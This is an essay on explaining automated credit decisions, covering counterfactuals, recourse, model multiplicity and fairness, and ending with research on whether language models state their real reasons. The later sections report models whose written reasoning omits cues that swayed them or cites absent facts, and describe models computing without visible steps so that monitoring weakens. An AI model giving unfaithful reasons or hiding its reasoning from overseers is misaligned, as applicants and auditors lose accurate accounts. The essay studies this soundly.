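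A poor distance measure can produce nonsensical advice. Plain squared distance spreads the change over every feature, so the advice to the applicant would be to earn about €95 more, stay 17 days longer and have missed 0.2 fewer payments. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. The search assigned students fractional and negative races. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the advice to one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4. With the deviation-weighted measure, the same student needed only an exam result of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

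The controller chooses the measure and therefore the answer. The lender might prefer to mention income, which sounds prudent, and omit a missed payment that the applicant might dispute. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss this danger as "explanation hacking", a term they take from Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, add that outsiders can hardly detect the selection without access to the model. They want a neutral body, probably a public one, to produce standardised explanations.

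One could try to remove the choice by making the answer unique. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) proves that its search has at most one solution for a linear model, given ordinary squared distance and a fixed safety margin. But someone still has to choose the distance and the margin, and the unique answer may not be the one the applicant can use. She can judge better than any formula whether a raise or a year's wait is easier for her, so the small lender should send all three. With twenty features the list would be far too long, so somebody has to select, and a few varied options are probably better than the single nearest.

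### Changes that a person can make

Not every counterfactual gives a person recourse, meaning steps they can take to get a better decision in future. In a test on German credit data by Turbal and colleagues, the first suggestion for one applicant was to change their age. After the researchers held age constant and limited the number of changes, the suggestion was to borrow less and over a shorter period.

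Berk Ustun and co-authors built such limits into the search for linear models in 2019. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, write that this method searches only feature values already present in the data, using integer programming, a technique for problems whose answers come in whole steps. This rules out impossible values such as a fifth of a missed payment. Other limits restrict the direction in which a feature can change. For example, a person's age can rise but not fall.

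Software that respects all these limits may still give poor advice. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, though it will eventually drop out of the two-year window. Another year at her address takes a year of waiting, which doesn't help if she needs the loan this month. Earning the extra €500 would take a 17% raise. Unless the missed payment is an error, she can't do much today.

Changing one input can also change others. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays €500 more, but in another city. She moves, so her time at her address falls to zero and the second hidden unit outputs zero. Her score is 2·(3.5 − 1) + 0 = 5, the same as before. The lender's sentence was true with everything else held constant, but because she moved, she would have needed €1,000 more instead of €500.

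Amir-Hossein Karimi and co-authors responded to this problem with causal recourse, which looks for the cheapest action instead of the nearest record. In the notation of König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, the method minimises the cost c(x, a) of an action a, subject to

P(approval | x, do(a)) ≥ t

The expression do(a) means the person carries out action a and its effects spread to her other features, and t is the chance of success the adviser wants. For the applicant, "take the job in the other city" would fail the condition, but "ask your present employer for a raise" might pass it.

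The difficulty is knowing how the features affect one another. A version tailored to the individual needs a full set of causal equations, while a rougher version uses average effects and needs only a diagram of what influences what. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. They also argue that treating features as independent suits a person who is checking her data for mistakes. This seems right, because if the missed payment belongs to somebody else, correcting it will not change her income or address, and she really would have scored 9.

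### Refused again

Now suppose the applicant gets her €500 raise within a few months, without moving, and reapplies. Meanwhile, the lender has become more cautious and raised its threshold to 7. She scores 6, and the lender refuses her again. An extra year at her address would not have been enough either. Only removing the missed payment, the most distant of the three changes, would still be enough.

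This follows from the method itself. A search for the smallest sufficient change stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, so a small shift of the boundary can undo it. Rawal and colleagues show under simplifying assumptions that cheaper recourse has a higher expected chance of failing after an update. They also measured failures. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it refused, trained a second model on newer or corrected data, and checked how much of the advice still worked. For German credit data, the second model refused these shares of the people who would have followed the advice exactly:

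| Model | Wachter's method | Ustun's method | Causal recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.9% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 36.8% | 35% | 96.1% |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before) | 23.7% | 8% | 12.5% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 100% | No figure |
| Larger neural network | 0% | 0% | No figure |

These figures show no obvious pattern, and with only 900 records in each version of the data, any apparent pattern could be chance. They do show that causal recourse gives no protection against a new model. Accuracy gives no protection either. On American bail records, a logistic regression from 1978 and its replacement from 1980 were both right about 95% of the time, yet the replacement rejected 98% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method.

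Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. If the lender tells everybody to stay another year at their address, many will do so only to raise their score. Time at an address will then predict repayment less well, and the retrained model will give it less weight. König and colleagues simulated this effect with a model fitted to American college data. After many simulated applicants had followed the advice and the researchers refitted the model, those applicants' acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% under both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse. It did not fall when the advice was limited to changes that improve the outcome itself, which in lending would mean making applicants more likely to repay. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier, so the 80% figure illustrates the risk but doesn't predict its size in practice. They also prove that even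 advice about real causes can fail in some settings if the model relies on symptoms.

Even if the model stays the same, the advice can fail because the person's circumstances change while she acts on it. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which advice failed more often the stronger the trend in the data, including advice from methods designed to tolerate uncertainty. The paper's remedy requires a forecast of how the features will change. Time can also help the applicant: if her raise takes a year to arrive, she will by then have four years at her address, and her score of 7 will meet the new threshold.

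### What a guarantee covers

The obvious defence is to recommend more than the smallest change that would reverse the decision. This also helps with the separate problem of people almost following the advice, which *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists as imperfect execution. With €490 more instead of €500, the applicant would score 5.98 and the lender would refuse her.

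ElliCE chooses the margin mathematically. Many different models may fit the lender's past data almost equally well, and any of them could be next year's model. The method looks for the nearest record that even the least favourable of them would approve. For a linear model with weights θ and threshold t, the altered record x′ must satisfy

θ·x′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The first term is the ordinary score and the square root is the safety margin. ε is how much worse than the current model an alternative model is allowed to fit, and the matrix H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The margin is therefore large for records whose scores the data do not determine precisely. If the margin were 1 point for the applicant, she would have to aim for 7 instead of 6, and the advice would be €1,000 more a month instead of €500.

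On credit data from the American scoring company FICO, every model in the retraining test approved every record that ElliCE proposed for a neural network. An older method, T:Rex, achieved this for 83% of its records, though the changes it proposed were about a tenth smaller. ElliCE's guarantee covers only an approximation of the set of nearly equal models, and for neural networks that approximation varies only the last layer's weights.

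Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how well such promises hold under other kinds of update. They tried counterfactuals from eight methods on models altered in eight ways, from small changes to the weights to retraining on resampled data or with a different architecture. On a set of American home-equity credit records, 52.1% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method still worked on average. For three of the robust methods, BetaRCE, RNCE and RobX, the figure was 97.8% to 100%, but their counterfactuals required changes at least twice as large.

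A formal guarantee was a poor guide to these results. The certificates of two methods cover small shifts in a model's weights. These shifts altered 0.95% of the models' predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. One of the two methods, APΔS, did well on the credit records. There, 94.7% of its counterfactuals survived, and it required smaller changes than Wachter's method. On breast cancer data, however, 94% of its counterfactuals survived the weight shifts but only 11% survived retraining on the same data from a different random start. Counterfactuals from the other method, RNCE, survived nearly every model change, but its certificate does not guarantee this.

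No margin of this kind protects the applicant if the lender decides to take fewer risks. A commitment would protect her, such as "If you reapply within twelve months, earning at least €3,500 and with nothing else worse, we will approve you." The lender would then bear the cost if its new model rated her a bad risk. That seems fairer than making her bear it, since the lender gave the advice and controls the updates. A lender unwilling to promise anything should at least say that its advice is based on its current model.

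### What the sentence leaves out

A counterfactual is short, concerns the person's own data and requires no statistics. The Court of Justice suggested something very like it in paragraph 62 of the 2025 judgment. This is slightly odd, because the right is to information about the logic involved, and Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they "do not attempt to convey the logic involved".

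In the Court's defence, its wording could cover much more than the single nearest change. But even the small lender's full set of three sentences omits a lot. All three describe improvements, so the applicant would not learn from them that a second missed payment would cut her score from 5 to 2 and raise the income she needs at her present address from €3,500 to €5,000. She also would not learn that an extra year at an address helps only some applicants.

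Silence about a feature is also easy to misread. In the law school example, the nearest counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which proved that the network used race. Those for white students left race alone, although the same network had scored them. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that doesn't mention a feature is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. (Whether counterfactuals give people enough to contest a decision is a separate question.)

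The applicant may also want to know why the model weighs her details as it does. Even after learning that a fourth year at her address would have helped her as much as an extra €500 a month, she could reasonably ask how the two are related. Changing her record can't answer that. The lender would have to check whether the customers in its training data who stayed longer at one address repaid more often.

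## Does a simplified explanation hold for the person who asks?

A simplified explanation usually holds for people whose records resemble many others. It is less dependable for people with unusual records, who may also be more likely to ask for one. Edwards and Veale raised this concern in 2017 and also pointed out that some decisions depend on so many features, or such strange ones, that no short account can be both accurate and intelligible.

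### Too many features, or features without meaning

Edwards and Veale observe that explanations work best when a model has few features and combines them simply, so that each one always raises or always lowers the score. A sentence about a single feature is accurate only if that feature has the same effect whatever the others are. Three features can interact in three pairs, and twenty features in 190. The 100,000 variables that LinkedIn claimed to hold on each user could interact in about five billion pairs. A controller can shorten the explanation by leaving out the interactions, but it will then be wrong for the people whose scores those interactions affect.

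People can sometimes understand an explanation that involves many features. They take in thousands of pixels at a glance, and a job applicant could make sense of a cover letter with the decisive words highlighted. Explanations are harder to understand when the features themselves mean nothing to people. Edwards and Veale give the example of text that a user types into a box and then deletes without posting. If a model linked deleting more text to repaying less often, the lender could report this accurately, but the applicant still wouldn't know what it had to do with her loan.

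A French law lets people ask for the weights used in some administrative decisions. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale warn that a court might see no point in ordering disclosure if the weighted inputs don't correspond to anything the person would recognise.

### A second applicant

Even three features with ordinary names can cause problems. The small lender's second applicant earns €2,000 a month (I = 2), has missed three payments (M = 3) and has lived at his address for five years (Y = 5). The first hidden unit computes 2 − 3 = −1 and the second computes 5 − 6 = −1. Both output zero, so his score is 0.

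The extra €500 a month that would have got the first applicant approved does nothing for him, and neither does another year at his address. A method that looks only at the slope of the score at his record returns 0 for all three features, as if nothing about him mattered. In fact each feature could get him approved by itself, but only through a large change:

| Single change | New score |
|---|---|
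| Income of €6,000 | 6 |
| Twelve years at his address | 6 |
| Two missed payments instead of three | 1 |
| One missed payment | 5 |
| No missed payments | 9 |

LIME does slightly better. With the same kind of neighbours and weights as for the first applicant, it gives 0.21 points per €1,000 of income, −0.71 per missed payment and 0.21 per year. This correctly puts missed payments first. But by this formula, this applicant would need to earn about €27,000 more a month, when €4,000 more is enough.

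The decision tree extracted earlier, "approve if I ≥ 4, or if M = 0 and I ≥ 2", agreed with the network in 91% of 32 cases. It correctly refuses the applicant, but it implies that an income of €4,000 a month would be enough for approval. At that income, the network would still give him a score of only 2. None of the 32 cases had more than one missed payment, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how well the tree handles applicants who, like him, have missed more than one.

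A comparison with a distant customer is more useful here. Compared with the customer who earns €4,000, has no missed payments and has lived at the same address for four years, his Shapley values are −3 for income, −9.5 for missed payments and +0.5 for the address. These values still don't show him what to do. The most practical route is to pay on time and wait. Once two of the missed payments have dropped out of the two-year window and he has been at his address for six years, he will score 2 + 4 = 6. A search that starts from his record and follows the slope can't find this route because there is no slope at that point.

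### The people a simplification leaves out

Edwards and Veale called people with unusual records "rare birds". They reasoned that people who find a result odd are more likely than average to have unusual data, and that a simplified model leaves out unusual cases, much as a trend line misses scattered points. They asked whether the simplified model's errors are spread at random or concentrated among the people who would want an explanation, and wrote that "we lack empirical research in this area".

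Researchers have since studied a related question, which is whether explanations are worse for some demographic groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often LIME's local formulas gave the same class as the model they were explaining. This table shows how many percentage points the worst-served group fell below the average:

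| Prediction | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Law student passes the bar | Race (five groups) | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so fidelity can be high on average but much lower for one group. That group can be the majority. For the neural network on the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average. That sex must therefore have made up about two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means the men.

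SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature. This offers limited reassurance, because its attributions add up to the model's output for every person. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features, as a lender writing a short letter would have to do. The researchers also retrained LIME's formulas, giving extra weight to the cases the formulas had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but did not close them.

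Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on data about German credit applicants, students and American defendants. One of their tests adds a little noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five. If the model's prediction changes a lot, the explanation has left out something important. Across all their measures, 30 of 162 comparisons showed a significant difference between groups, when about eight would be expected by chance. On the noise test, significant gaps were more common for neural networks than for simple models, except in the credit data. There, three of the six methods had significant gaps between men and women when explaining a simple model, and none did when explaining a neural network.

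Language models have produced much higher figures. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found significant gender differences in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of model, method, measure, dataset and training run. However, the model's task in two of their four test sets was to identify gender, so the figure can't be applied to lending. The differences persisted after they trained models from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for the gendered words, so the explanation methods must be part of the cause.

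Counterfactuals can also be unequal by requiring larger changes from one group than from another. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, generated 3,357 counterfactuals from five credit and income datasets. The type of model made no significant difference to the gap between groups, but the search method did. The gap was largest with a method that returned the nearest real person whom the model approved, and it almost disappeared with a method that could construct new records. This is likely because someone with few similar people in the data has to change more to match an approved person.

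Making the decisions fairer did not reliably narrow the average gap in distance. When Cavus and Yardimci reweighted the training data to equalise outcomes, the gap rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both numbers are small, since the greatest possible distance is 1.

None of these studies measured who requests explanations. They generated explanations for people in test data and compared the groups. Edwards and Veale wrote in 2018 that very few ordinary people make access requests and that mostly journalists and insiders use them effectively, but they gave no figures. The idea that people who ask have unusual records is therefore a plausible guess. A credit bureau could test it by checking in its own files whether its explanations are less faithful for people who asked than for everyone else.

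### When equally good models disagree

An explanation can describe the lender's model exactly and still give the applicant a reason that depended on luck. The small lender's network and the formula 2I − 4M + Y make the same decision in 31 of the 32 whole-number cases. The exception is a customer who earns €4,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for one year. The network gives her a score of 6, and the formula gives her 5.

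Suppose the lender's records include two such customers, one who repaid and one who didn't. Each model is right about one of them, so the models are equally accurate. The data give the lender no reason to prefer either model, yet the lender's choice determines whether the next such customer gets a loan.

This is called model multiplicity. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, define the set of near-equal models as every model h for which

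L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

L is the error rate on the data, h* is the best model and ε is the tolerance. This set of models is usually called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of one crime.

Two models can also agree on a decision for different reasons. Both lenders refuse the second applicant, who scores −3 under the plain formula. Every fact counts under that formula, and he would need an income of €6,500 or fourteen years at his address to be approved. Under the network, small changes have no effect, and he would need €6,000 or twelve years.

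Error rates limit how often such models can disagree about a decision. If there are two possible results, two models disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, so models that are each wrong 10% of the time can disagree in at most 20% of cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, cites a finding that independently trained models disagree about as often as each one errs, which would be about 10% in this example. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, described in the previous section, retraining on resampled data changed 4.9% of predictions.

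Singh and Castillo studied the problem in RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They built new models from the records of 17,542 releases and found that equally accurate ones agreed considerably more than the theoretical minimum. But these were simple scoring systems that the researchers required to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, and neural networks could probably disagree more.

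The Court of Justice asks for the procedure "actually applied", so in law "the logic involved" is the logic of the model that the lender used. A true account of that model can still mislead. "You needed another €500 a month" is a fact about one model, and another model that fits the evidence equally well might have approved the applicant as she was. Every threshold produces hard cases, and two loan officers might disagree too, but that is no reason to keep an applicant who wants to contest the decision from knowing that another model might have approved her.

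### Telling people how far to trust an explanation

One remedy is to state an explanation's error alongside it, but that error depends heavily on where the controller measures it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted simple formulas around 50 borderline points of a neural network with two features. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, a typical miss of about 23 percentage points in the predicted probability. Close to the points themselves it was 0.1094, or about 33 percentage points. This larger error has little effect on the neighbourhood average because only about 4% of the test points should fall that close. If the test points were scattered in the same way across twenty features, practically none would.

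Burger also proposes a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the explanation ÷ error of a constant guess)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means that the explanation is no better than giving the same answer for everybody nearby. The average was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 near the points. For the second applicant the score is undefined, because the model's output stays at 0 for small changes and the formula would divide by zero. "Your score stays at 0 whatever small change you make" is a completely faithful local explanation but useless to him, so low error alone does not make an explanation useful.

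The test records may also be unrealistic. When Burger generated records by adding random noise to American census data, about 73% contained physically impossible values, such as a negative age or a work week of more than 168 hours. An error measured on such records therefore partly reflects cases that could never occur.

A lender could instead tell the applicant how confident the model is about her, which would answer Edwards and Veale's question, "Am I a difficult case?" But this could mislead someone like the second applicant. His score of 0 is the lowest the network can give, so his refusal looks as certain as a refusal can, even if the lender has hardly ever dealt with anyone like him.

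Disagreement between models is a better warning sign. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. They recommend training further models with different settings or data, keeping those with similar accuracy, and measuring how much their predictions differ for each person. The organisation using the system would receive this figure and could send cases where the models disagree to a human. The figure would be at least as useful to an applicant preparing to contest her refusal.

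*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of ten equally good university admissions models that split five to five over an applicant called Mike but all accept Mary, whose grade average is 0.01 higher. Mary's result looks secure only if nobody checks similar records. Agreement among models also doesn't make a decision right, since models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

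Singh and Castillo would change the decision as well as report the conflict. Their policy gives each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally accurate models assigns. An equivalent lending policy would approve anyone whom at least one such model approves. That would help the customer with €4,000 a month and one year at her address, but not the second applicant, whom both models refuse. The lender would have to fix the set of models in advance, because adding a model can increase approvals but never reduce them.

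Edwards and Veale place more hope in letting people explore a model themselves, as some online credit-score tools already do. The second applicant could enter €500 more and see no change, then remove his missed payments one at a time and watch the score go from 0 to 1, 5 and 9. In a few minutes he would learn more about his refusal than he could from any of the local methods. Critics often object that repeated queries would let people game the system, but Edwards and Veale believe this worry is overstated.

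Exploration becomes harder as the number of features grows. If no single change would help, an applicant facing twenty features has 190 pairs to try, before considering how large each change should be. If the model uses traces of behaviour such as deleted text, the applicant also won't know which alternative values are realistic.

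## Can a language model give the reasons for its own decision?

A language model can always write reasons for a decision, but they may not be the reasons that produced it. The model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the calculation behind the decision.

### From three features to free text

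Suppose the small lender replaces its network with a language model and invites applicants to write a paragraph about themselves. The lender no longer has a list of features. The paragraph contains the applicant's income and missed payment, but also her name, spelling and tone, and any of these could affect the result. The model has billions of weights, and none of them applies specifically to income, as a weight in the old network did.

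The lender may also lose the consistency that Selbst and Powles relied on, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested how language models score CVs with and without cues about the candidate's gender or origin. For two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the cues made no statistically significant difference to scores or ranks. The cues changed GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as rerunning the model did, and changed GPT-6.1 Sol's less than rerunning it did. According to the study, this instability can hide bias. It also means that some candidates miss a shortlist by chance, and no fact in their CVs explains why.

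Figures on how widely organisations use such systems are rough. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those lenders, 63% relied on outside suppliers' systems for work such as sorting documents, underwriting and risk scoring. These figures cover AI of every kind, so they don't show how often a language model reads an application. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from American lenders, now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

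### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the output. "Your income is low for a loan of this size" would be plausible for most refused applicants, regardless of which factors had determined the model's output. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* argues that fluency makes an ungrounded credit explanation more dangerous, because people find it more persuasive than the correct one.

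Nobody can simply read a model's real reasons from its billions of weights, so researchers try to infer them from its behavior. They change a detail of the input that should not matter, then check whether the decision changes and whether the detail appears in the model's stated reasons. Miles Turpin and co-authors introduced this test in 2023. They added irrelevant cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues swayed the models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning.

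Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the test for decisions about people. One language model reads a few applications and proposes concepts that might matter, such as religion or tone. It then writes two versions of each application, x⁺ with the concept made prominent and x⁻ with it removed. The effect of the concept on the model under test is

Δ = share of x⁺ versions approved − share of x⁻ versions approved

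The researchers report an "unverbalized bias" if decisions flip significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the model's reasoning cites the concept in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. "Bias" here means only a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants with a minority religion, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between versions.

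That effect and its reported significance level imply about 350 flipped decisions, roughly 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 against it. A flip in one person's case is therefore weak evidence that religion decided it, although the pattern over many cases is clear.

The study tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In the loan task, five of them favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without citing gender. Two models approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often. An applicant would be unlikely to guess that her tone had counted against her, and the model's reasons would probably not help her find out.

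These effects are small, and the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended concept, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed concepts. A model can also pass the test without being faithful, because the test counts a fact as mentioned even if the model dismisses it as irrelevant when it did affect the decision. One race-related concept appeared in the reasoning of 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, but in loan cases Grok's reasoning tended to describe such facts as "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

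Another way to check a language model's stated reasons is to compare them with SHAP values computed for the model itself, as *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) do. A mismatch doesn't prove that a stated reason is false, because SHAP values depend on the reference used. The second study also shows that a model that can write about credit may not be good at judging it. Its four models scored between 0.59 and 0.67 at predicting loan repayment, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

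### Reasons with no basis in the file

Agarwal and colleagues found a different failure, in which models gave reasons that nothing in the application supported. They took 8,373 American mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, and gave each one to four small language models twice. The first version was as recorded. The second kept the applicant's finances the same but replaced the neighbourhood figures with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The models had to approve or deny each application and, if they denied it, choose from nine standard reasons.

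Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history in many refusals, although the applications contained none. Among Georgia applications from majority-Black neighbourhoods that it refused in both versions, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the original versions and 45.9% of the "white" ones. An applicant who received this reason might spend months repairing a credit record that the model was never given.

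Mistral-7B refused the original and "white" versions of the applications at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little wrong. But among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and only 7.7% of the "white" versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason given only as "other". When the researchers added a request for fair and unbiased decisions to the ordinary instructions, the number of combinations of model, state and group with a significant gap in the use of "other" rose from 20 to 35 out of 60.

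The study's required format put the decision before the reasons. Each word a language model writes can depend only on what comes before it, so the reasons cannot have influenced the decisions. Asking for the reasons first makes such influence possible, but the reasons may still be incomplete. The models in Turpin's experiments reasoned before answering, yet did not mention the cue.

The models had seven or eight billion weights and were much less capable than the best ones now available. They may have relied on the neighbourhood because they lacked information a real underwriter would have, such as a credit score. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a current commercial system, but a lender using one would need to check for the same failure.

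### Models that reason before they answer

The evidence is mixed on whether the long working that reasoning models write before they answer provides better explanations. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and co-authors that added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

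Young extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The measured rate also depended on how responses were classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

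A refused applicant would normally see only the final answer, not the working. A keyword count found acknowledgement of the hint in the working in about 87.5% of cases, and in the answer in about 28.6%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. Part of it may be due to brevity, since answers are usually much shorter than the working, but the applicant lacks the information either way.

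Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with a similar model that had not had the same training on the loan task. Both models had the same number of unmentioned biases, though not the same ones. Young cites another study in which reasoning models were considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only exam questions and a single type of hint. The loan result is more relevant to decisions about people, because exam questions are very different from loan applications.

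### Is the written reasoning becoming better evidence?

There is a good argument for trusting written reasoning on hard problems. If a model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps, the text must contain at least part of the real calculation. The argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this is happening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening faster than expected. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*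 (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

Judging a loan application is probably much easier than doing 40 minutes' worth of mathematics. The small lender's old formula takes only a few steps of arithmetic. A model that can do that much mathematics without writing out its steps doesn't need to write anything before refusing an applicant, so what it does write may leave out the calculation that led to the refusal.

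Newer models are unlikely to solve this problem by themselves. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models that predict text better before further training also reason better without written steps. Later training by trial and error, or on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well written reasoning can be monitored, but they expect it to become a poorer guide as models grow more capable.

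Even so, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and outputs. A lender has a strong reason to investigate if the reasoning behind a refusal mentions the applicant's religion, but learns much less if it doesn't.

Developers can also train models to give better reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards written reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output, and reports that the reasoning and output became more consistent. This consistency is useful to an applicant, but consistent reasoning can still omit a factor that influenced the decision. For example, "Refuse, because her debts are too high" predicts the refusal perfectly, even if the applicant's tone was the deciding factor.

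### Putting the numbers into words

A lender can use a language model more safely by keeping it out of the decision. An ordinary credit model produces the score, a method such as SHAP calculates how much each factor contributed, and the language model turns the results into a letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) tested language models both at putting a given ranking of factors into words and at working out the ranking themselves. It concludes that they are best suited to putting auditable rankings into words and should not replace the methods that calculate them.

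The advantage is that somebody can compare the letter with the numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) scores such texts on whether they give the right values, signs and ranks. The first applicant's attributions, compared with the customer who scored 12, were −2 for income, −4 for the missed payment and −1 for time at her address. A letter to her could go wrong in several ways:

| Sentence in the letter | What is wrong |
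|---|---|
| "Your missed payment cost you 3 points." | The value |
| "Your time at your address counted in your favour." | The sign |
| "Your income was the main reason." | The rank |
| "You cannot be approved until the missed payment drops off your record." | The advice |

The last sentence is false, because another year at her address would be enough. A check of values, signs and ranks would not detect the error, because the sentence contradicts none of the three numbers.

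Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a letter to the applicant for one case in the German credit data. The letter gives the estimated risk as 70%, against a threshold of 25%, names the length of the loan as the strongest factor, and advises the applicant to ask for a shorter one, "ideally closer to 18 months". The letter got full marks in the study for values, signs and ranks, but those marks don't establish that the credit model would approve an 18-month loan. The lender could check this by running the application again with the shorter term. The letter also doesn't state the comparison that makes loan length the strongest factor, so it has the same weakness as the attributions it is based on.

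### Whether a self-written reason could satisfy the Court

The Court of Justice requires the lender to show which procedure it "actually applied". If the language model itself made the decision, its account is not enough to show this. The account may be right, but the lender needs other evidence that it is.

A lender can test a model's reasons by making it decide the same case again with one fact changed, as often as the lender likes. Nobody can do this with a loan officer. This difference weakens a objection that a lender could raise with some merit, that loan officers also invent reasons after the event and nobody tests those.

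It would help for a lender to disclose the instructions it gave the model, since they are part of the procedure, but they do not show how the model applied them. When Agarwal and colleagues told models to disregard the neighbourhood, the average gap in refusals fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 4.1 to 4.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. A lender that sent applicants this instruction as its explanation would be describing a rule that neither model fully followed.

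The lender would do better to treat each stated reason as a guess and test it. If the stated reason is the missed payment, the lender can remove the payment from the application and run both versions many times. It could then report a result such as "The system refused your application in 18 of 20 runs, and approved it in 19 of 20 once we removed the missed payment." This would be a true statement about the system, and roughly the type the Court suggested in paragraph 62. The lender should run the test itself instead of asking the model what would have changed the result. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that language models are unreliable at finding the smallest change that would alter a result. Even a careful test covers only the facts the lender thought to vary, so it could miss an effect of the applicant's tone.

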